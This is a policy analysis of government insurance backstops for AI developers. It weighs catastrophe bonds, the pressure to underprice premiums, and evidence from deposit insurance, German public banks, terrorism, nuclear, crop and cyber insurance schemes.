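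Investors could put a price on the probability of a catastrophe by buying *catastrophe bonds*. These pay a high return, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue such bonds and pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an audited index of each developer's safety. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an additional four to six times that for taking the risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would therefore get $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

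Investors demand several times the expected loss, so the surcharge could be steep. Halving the expected loss from 2% to 1% would cut the annual payment from between 10% and 14% of the cover to between 5% and 7%. On $500 million of cover, that saves $25 million to $35 million a year, far too little to pay for $600 million of care. If a government charged 10% to 14% for the $60 billion layer, the premium would be $6 billion to $8.4 billion a year, at least five times the average loss. Governments can borrow more cheaply than investors, so they may not need to charge as much. How much less they can charge before the difference becomes a subsidy is the question on which Lucas disagreed with official accounts of the 2008 rescues.

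AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was larger than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean investors could not understand the product. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody still has to assess and quantify the risk before a bond can be sold, so the bonds cannot replace audits and safety standards.

### Pressure to charge too little

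Even a government that knew the right premium might not charge it. A handful of developers would notice the cost every year, while taxpayers would hardly notice the subsidy if the premium were too low. Officials who want their country to lead in AI will be inclined to see the premium as an obstacle. CSIS, which supports a backstop partly to speed up the adoption of AI, describes insurance policy as a form of industrial policy. Trout wants the private insurers in his 2025 plan to hold high ratings for financial strength, partly so that they can resist the AI industry's pressure to undercharge, but governments face no comparable check.

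If lobbying cut every premium by the same proportion, a developer could still have enough incentive to take care. With a $40 billion retention and premiums at half the proper price, the gain from care is $700 million, which is enough to make it worthwhile. At a quarter of the proper price, the gain falls to $550 million, which is too little.

The government could also charge developers according to their risk and then refund the average fee to each. With five developers, one that took extra care would save $600 million on its fee and lose $120 million of its refund, which would bring its total gain from care to $880 million. The industry as a whole would pay nothing on net, which should make the scheme easier to pass, but the government would build up no reserve for an accident and the scheme would do little to restrain activity.

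Lobbying over the slope, meaning the discount a company earns for taking precautions, would be more harmful. A company might persuade officials to rate it as safe, or find that $50 million of paperwork earned the same discount as $600 million of real precautions. Trout's survey has an advantage here because independent experts would estimate the risk instead of officials, although the legislature could still vote to charge less than the survey implied.

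A high retention offers some protection because it gives the developer a reason to take care even in years when the premium is wrong. But officials would be tempted to waive the retention after an accident. If the owners saw a 50% chance of a waiver and the premium were half the proper price, they would gain $500 million from taking care, which would not be enough to persuade them to do it.

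## What happened where guarantees were made explicit or withdrawn

No government has yet sold AI developers a guarantee, so evidence on the argument's last two premises must come from other industries. Legislatures have written guarantees into law for bank deposits, terrorism losses and nuclear accidents, and in 2001 Germany agreed to withdraw one from its public banks. These cases suggest whether an explicit promise makes anyone more careful, and whether people stop expecting further help once the promise has a limit.

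### Deposit insurance in Europe

In *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, Gropp and Vesala (2004) argue that introducing deposit insurance can make banks more careful in a country where everybody already expected the government to rescue all of a bank's creditors. If the new law covers only depositors, other creditors may conclude that they could lose money, and charge risky banks more. Economists usually worry that deposit insurance makes banks careless, because insured depositors have no reason to avoid a risky bank.

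In one model, a bank decides how much effort to spend checking its borrowers. Creditors charge a careful bank less, but only on money they think they could lose. The bank's effort therefore rises with the share of its funding that creditors consider at risk.

| Arrangement | Chance of rescue for depositors | Chance of rescue for other creditors | Share of funding at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
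| Implicit guarantee that most people believe in | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Explicit deposit insurance with a limit people believe | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Explicit deposit insurance with a limit nobody believes | 100% | 90% | 4% |
| Little expectation of rescue | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A country that moves from the first row to the second makes its banks more careful, because four times as much of their funding is now at risk. A country that starts from the last row makes its banks less careful with the same law. In general, credible deposit insurance increases care if

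*α* < *B* / (1 − *D* + *B*)

where *α* is the deposits' share of funding, and *D* and *B* are the chances of rescue that depositors and other creditors had expected before the law. If those chances were equal, the law increases care only if they were higher than the deposits' share, which is 60% here.

The fifth premise is false in the third row. Depositors have a firm guarantee, other creditors still expect a free one, and the bank has less reason to be careful than before the law.

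Gropp and Vesala tested the model on data from 1992 to 1998 for 128 banks in the 15 countries then in the European Union. A 1994 directive required every member state to insure deposits up to at least €20,000, and four of them had no explicit scheme. Gropp and Vesala date the new schemes to 1996 in Greece and Portugal, 1997 in Sweden, and after the study period in Finland. Banks with explicit insurance had fewer problem loans, and their share prices fluctuated less once the researchers removed market-wide movements. These fluctuations were 25% smaller for all but the biggest banks. Banks with more than 12% of their country's banking assets showed no change, probably because their creditors still expected a rescue.

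The evidence is suggestive at best. Sweden and Finland had banking crises at the start of the period, so Swedish banks might have looked safer by 1997 regardless of the law. Gropp and Vesala repeated the test on the four countries alone and still found a reduction in risk, but they had only 56 observations. They also found that banks responded to the new schemes by relying more on insured deposits, which reduced the share of funding at risk.

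Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability*, used data on 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, especially where interest rates were deregulated and institutions were weak. The link was stronger where the scheme covered more, where it had a fund, and where the government ran it.

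Both studies could be right, because they cover different countries. Gropp and Vesala point out that the evidence of harm comes largely from developing countries and the United States in the 1920s. If a country has no workable way to close a bank, creditors will not believe the government would let them lose money, which puts the country in the table's third row. If hardly anyone trades the bank's other debt, no creditor has both the motive and the means to charge it more for taking risks. For such countries, Gropp and Vesala think officials might do better to leave their intentions vague.

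The finding about funds is some evidence against a priced backstop. Schemes usually build up a fund by charging banks in advance, so charging did not prevent the harm. But most schemes at the time charged a flat rate, so the finding is weak evidence about risk-based premiums.

People can also stop believing in the limit on insured deposits years after a scheme begins. According to *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, a review of the research, the American bank rescues of 2023 reopened the debate about whether to insure all deposits explicitly, and whether that would lead banks to take more risk.

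### How German public banks reacted to losing a guarantee

Until 2001, German governments guaranteed the debts of public banks. Most were small savings banks owned by local governments, and a few were large regional banks called Landesbanken, owned by the federal states and the savings banks. Private competitors complained that the guarantee was an illegal subsidy, and on July 17, 2001 Germany and the European Commission agreed to end it. Because the decision came from a competition dispute rather than a banking crisis, researchers can attribute later changes to the loss of the guarantee with more confidence than they could after a rescue.

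Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest business customers, while German banks that had never had the guarantee did nothing of the kind. The 2010 working paper of the same title gives the size of the changes:

- The average borrower's score for financial health rose by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%.
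- The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest, although they were safer.
- Savings banks that had lent to weaker firms before 2001 improved their lending the most.
- In the twelve weeks after the announcement, the extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds averaged 0.51 percentage points, up from 0.45 in the twelve weeks before. For other banks' bonds it barely moved.

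A second change may explain some of the later improvement. In December 2003 the savings banks learned that their payments into regional support funds would depend on the risk of their loans, instead of being set at a flat rate. This risk-based premium should also have encouraged safer lending. But the savings banks' share of business lending had already dropped in 2001 and 2002, and the bond market had reacted within weeks.

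The Landesbanken, which lost the same guarantee on the same day, took more risk instead. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that after July 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies than other banks did, and at lower interest rates. The change was largest at the Landesbanken that expected the biggest cuts to their credit ratings. Seven Landesbanken also sponsored 7% of the world's asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that pays for holdings such as mortgage securities. Several Landesbanken needed rescues in the financial crisis that followed.

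Fischer and colleagues explain this by two effects that arrived at different times. As soon as the decision came out, the banks could expect higher borrowing costs and smaller future profits, so they had less to lose by taking risks. Restraint from worried lenders should have followed when the guarantee ended, but the agreement let public banks issue guaranteed bonds for another four years, as long as the bonds matured by the end of 2015. The Landesbanken, which relied on the bond market, used those years to borrow heavily at the old low rates. Because the new bonds were guaranteed, the lenders who bought them had no reason to watch the banks, even though the banks now had less reason to be careful.

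The savings banks had the same four years, but they had less use for cheap bonds because they raised most of their money from depositors, who had other insurance. They were also small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, so investors could believe that a government would let one fail. Fischer and colleagues write that a weaker implicit guarantee replaced the Landesbanken's explicit one, since the states still owned the banks and officials later treated them as too important to fail.

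If officials convinced lenders that no AI developer would ever be rescued, developers' borrowing costs would similarly rise at once and their expected future profits would fall. Their owners would then have less to lose and might take bigger risks. Whether developers became safer overall would depend on how soon lenders began offering lower rates to those that acted more safely.

### The terrorism programme

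Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 to restore the cover that insurers had withdrawn after September 11. According to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026), commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover under the act, customers may decline it, and the Treasury bears part of the insurers' losses. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way after a large AI disaster. They warn that about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

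The programme divides a loss in five steps:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism. Insured losses must exceed $5 million for that, and must exceed $200 million before the Treasury pays anything.
2. Each insurer bears its own losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the types of insurance that the programme covers.
3. Above that amount, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer pays 20%.
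4. If insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.
5. The Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. After a moderate attack it must collect 140% of what it paid. After a very large one it may leave some of the cost with taxpayers.

An insurer that earned $2 billion in premiums last year and loses $1.4 billion in an attack bears the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion. It therefore pays $600 million, and the Treasury pays $800 million. The insurer paid the Treasury nothing in advance for this cover. Commercial policyholders across the country later pay the surcharge, including those who bought no terrorism cover. The surcharge does not depend on how careful any insurer was, so *k* is zero in the formula for care.

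An insurer can do little to prevent an attack, but it can avoid insuring too many buildings in one place. Suppose an insurer covers several towers in one district and is considering adding another. An attack on the district has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the insurer $500 million for the new tower, so the average loss is $500,000 a year. If claims on the other towers would already exceed the deductible on the insurer's free federal reinsurance, it bears only $100,000 of that average loss and can profitably charge a premium well below $500,000. In a 2011 study of corporate insurance, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found that insurers spread their terrorism cover less widely than their ordinary property cover, and took this as a sign of moral hazard from the federal reinsurance. The comparison is imperfect, because the buildings whose owners want terrorism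 cover are concentrated in a few cities.

### Whether the act replaced the hope of aid

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2004), the economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei tested how investors valued the programme by examining share prices around thirteen events that led up to the act. Share prices mostly fell in the industries that the act was supposed to help, such as construction, banking, property and transport, where the economists had expected gains. The effect on property and casualty insurers' share prices was at best neutral, because the act took away their option not to offer terrorism cover.

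One of their explanations concerns the fifth premise. Before the act, investors may have expected the government to compensate businesses after the next attack, as it had compensated the airlines in 2001. Once businesses could buy subsidised insurance, a company that had chosen not to would have a weak claim to free aid. Suppose a property company had counted on an even chance of federal aid to cover a $200 million loss from an attack. That chance would be worth $100 million to the company if an attack occurred. If investors stopped expecting the aid, they would expect the company to have to buy insurance to replace it.

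If that is right, the explicit programme displaced part of an implicit one. But Brown and his co-authors offered two other explanations: the act got in the way of better private solutions, and it dealt poorly with nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. The events also took place while the United States was preparing for war in Iraq, and news of the war moved share prices too. The study is the best evidence available that an explicit backstop can lower expectations of further help, but it cannot separate that effect from the others.

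No attack has tested those expectations. The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the programme, according to the *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The broker Marsh estimates that around 40% of American businesses have no terrorism cover, and the programme does not cover their losses. It also does not pay the families of the dead, who would probably ask Congress for another fund like the one it created after September 11.

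The programme lapsed briefly in December 2014. Insurers had filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators in case this happened, and those exclusions took effect automatically, according to Senator Crapo's office in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers*. Policyholders lost their cover immediately and without notice. Congress revived the programme within two weeks. The Congressional Budget Office has warned that after a permanent lapse, fewer businesses would have cover, so Congress might spend more on relief after an attack, which would offset part of the apparent saving from ending the programme. This reasoning supports the idea that explicit cover and relief are substitutes, although it is a forecast of what politicians would do.

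Congress meant the programme to last three years and has renewed it four times. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* notes that many of the reforms gave private insurers a larger role. An insurer's deductible was 7% of premiums in 2003 and has been 20% since 2007, while the Treasury's share above the deductible has fallen from 90% to 80%. So lobbying preserved the subsidy but did not stop Congress from shrinking it. Officials can't tighten the terms of a guarantee in this way if they deny having given it.

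The current programme expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it until the end of 2034. From 2029, the bill would also raise the minimum loss for an event to count as an act of terrorism from $5 million to $10 million, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). A matching Senate bill had 31 co-sponsors that summer. Its backers had offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to APPA, an association of publicly owned electricity utilities that supports the extension. The Senate had not yet voted.

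### Nuclear power and the promise above the limit

American nuclear operators have worked under an explicit scheme since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At first, each operator bought the $60 million of private insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The government charged $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, so the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000. That fee covered the government's expected cost only if the yearly chance of a disaster that used the full $500 million was below about 1 in 5,600, and nobody knew whether it was.

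In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer with money from the industry. Commercial operators now have two layers of cover:

- Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, every reactor in the country owes up to about $166 million, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. With some 95 reactors, this raises nearly $16 billion.

Operators owe nothing above the total of about $16 billion. Ordinary bankruptcy would also cap their losses, but the act's cap protects even operators that could pay more. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they then owe the same amount for each reactor, regardless of where the accident happened or how safe the reactor is. An owner of twenty reactors could owe $3.3 billion for another operator's mistake, so it has a strong reason to check on its rivals. It gets no discount on this layer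 for improving its own plants.

Under the act, Congress will review any accident whose damage exceeds the liability limit and do whatever it considers necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public". If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days. But the act specifies no amount or source of money, and future Congresses do not have to approve the plan. The explicit scheme therefore contains an implicit backstop. In 1978 the Supreme Court relied on an earlier version of this assurance when it upheld the liability limit, in a case that residents near two planned plants had brought against Duke Power.

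The clause could matter a great deal. Victims of the Fukushima accident received more than ¥10 trillion, several times what the American layers could raise. But the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, too little to draw on the second layer.

The limit on liability weakens operators' incentive to be careful more than the clause does. Once claims pass $16 billion, an operator owes the same amount whether or not Congress compensates the remaining victims. The clause mainly affects people who live near a plant, who might otherwise demand a higher limit or oppose the plant.

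Experts disagreed about what the liability limit was worth to operators, even after decades of experience with it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it gave each reactor a subsidy of about $22 million a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. A government pricing an AI backstop would have far less information than they did.

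### Crop insurance and emergency payments to farmers

Subsidised crop insurance has not ended disaster relief for American farmers. Congress expanded the insurance in 1980, intending it to replace payments after droughts and floods, but still made emergency payments after the drought of 1988 and the Mississippi floods of 1993. A 1994 reform required farmers to buy basic cover if they wanted to keep other farm benefits. Two years later Congress let them skip the cover if they gave up their claim to emergency aid. In 1998 it paid for crop losses again, including uninsured farmers' losses. In December 2024 it approved roughly $31 billion for farmers, about two-thirds of it for disaster losses, although most major crops were insured and taxpayers were already paying around 60% of the premiums.

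The federal flood insurance programme, which long charged too little for the risk, has a similar record, since the government still gives grants to flooded households that had no policy. Farm and flood losses come every year and fall on voters whom politicians know well, so these cases probably overstate how often Congress would supplement an AI scheme. American deposit insurance, by contrast, has paid small depositors in full since 1934. It pays a depositor with $10,000 in a failed bank within days, so nobody has to ask Congress to help her. Explicit cover seems to replace relief for people it covers automatically and in full, but people it leaves out or pays only in part keep asking for help and often get it.

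### The undecided case of cyber insurance

Congress has not decided whether to create a federal backstop for cyberattacks, the risk closest to the payments outage. The modern debate began in June 2022 with a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report cited estimates of the loss from one severe incident that ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, and raised the possibility of a scheme like the terrorism programme (Banham, 2023, *Backstopping Losses*). The Treasury then asked the insurance industry for its views, and in 2026 it was still asking for comments on cyber losses.

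Supporters argue that insurers and reinsurers cannot spread cyber losses, because so many companies depend on the same technology. FDD notes that three companies dominate cloud computing and three operating systems run most personal computers. It adds that AI models able to find and exploit software flaws make the problem worse.

FDD proposes that insurers bear the first part of their losses and a small share of the rest, while the government pays the remainder up to a cap. Payment would begin when losses across the industry passed a set figure, without an official having to certify the event. That would avoid a weakness of the terrorism programme, in which the Treasury secretary decides after an attack whether the programme applies.

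However, the proposal prices coverage the way the terrorism programme does. FDD prefers a surcharge on policies after a disaster, at least in the early years, because nobody has the data to set an accurate premium beforehand. It leaves private insurers to reward safer companies, but by FDD's own account these insurers still rely mostly on what customers say about their own security, and rarely use the claims process to enforce the precautions customers said they had taken. An insurer that could pass most of its losses from a catastrophe to the government would have less reason to start checking customers' security.

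FDD does propose one condition that could help, which is that insurers share anonymised claims data, including what protection each victim had in place. With enough of this data, a government could eventually work out which precautions reduce losses and give discounts for them.

The proposal would also leave much room for ad hoc relief. American cyber insurers paid about $3 billion in claims in 2023, while White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. A backstop for insurers pays nothing to businesses without the right insurance, which reportedly included Jaguar Land Rover and also included many of the shops in the payments outage. FDD would also exclude acts of cyber war. If the government wants to protect people against those, FDD suggests that it either sell the cover itself or pay from general funds afterwards. Paying afterwards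 would leave some of the largest possible attacks under an implicit backstop.

### Design features that made a difference

Guarantees did the least harm where some creditors believed that the government would not save them. The smaller European banks and the German savings banks had such creditors. The largest European banks and the Landesbanken mostly did not, and a new law changed their behaviour little or made it worse. A frontier developer looks more like a Landesbank than a savings bank. An AI backstop that excluded developers' lenders would therefore need something beyond a sentence in the law, such as a tested plan for keeping a failed developer's models running while its lenders take losses. If lenders already expect no help from the government, explicitly promising it could only make them less careful.

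Germany's Landesbanken borrowed and expanded while their guarantees were still cheap. An AI developer could do much the same if it knew its cover would become expensive in four years. A government that replaced an implicit backstop with a priced one would therefore do better to start charging at once, even at a rough price.

These cases do little to test the fourth premise, that a risk-based charge restores care. The terrorism programme charges nothing in advance, Price-Anderson's government fee did not vary with safety, and the savings banks did not start paying risk-based contributions until two years after they lost their guarantee. Premiums that reward precautions may well work, but the case for them rests more on calculations than on experience with large public backstops.

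Governments had the most trouble keeping to limits on aid when the victims were sympathetic. Congress kept paying farmers and flooded households, and it stated in the nuclear law itself that it intended to help. An explicit scheme for AI could still work even if Congress paid more than it had promised. Suppose the government promises to cover $60 billion of losses above the developer's $40 billion, and a disaster costs $150 billion. If Congress pays households and shops the extra $50 billion, the developer's owners still lose their $40 billion, so they have no less reason to be careful. The extra money would mainly make banks and shops less careful.
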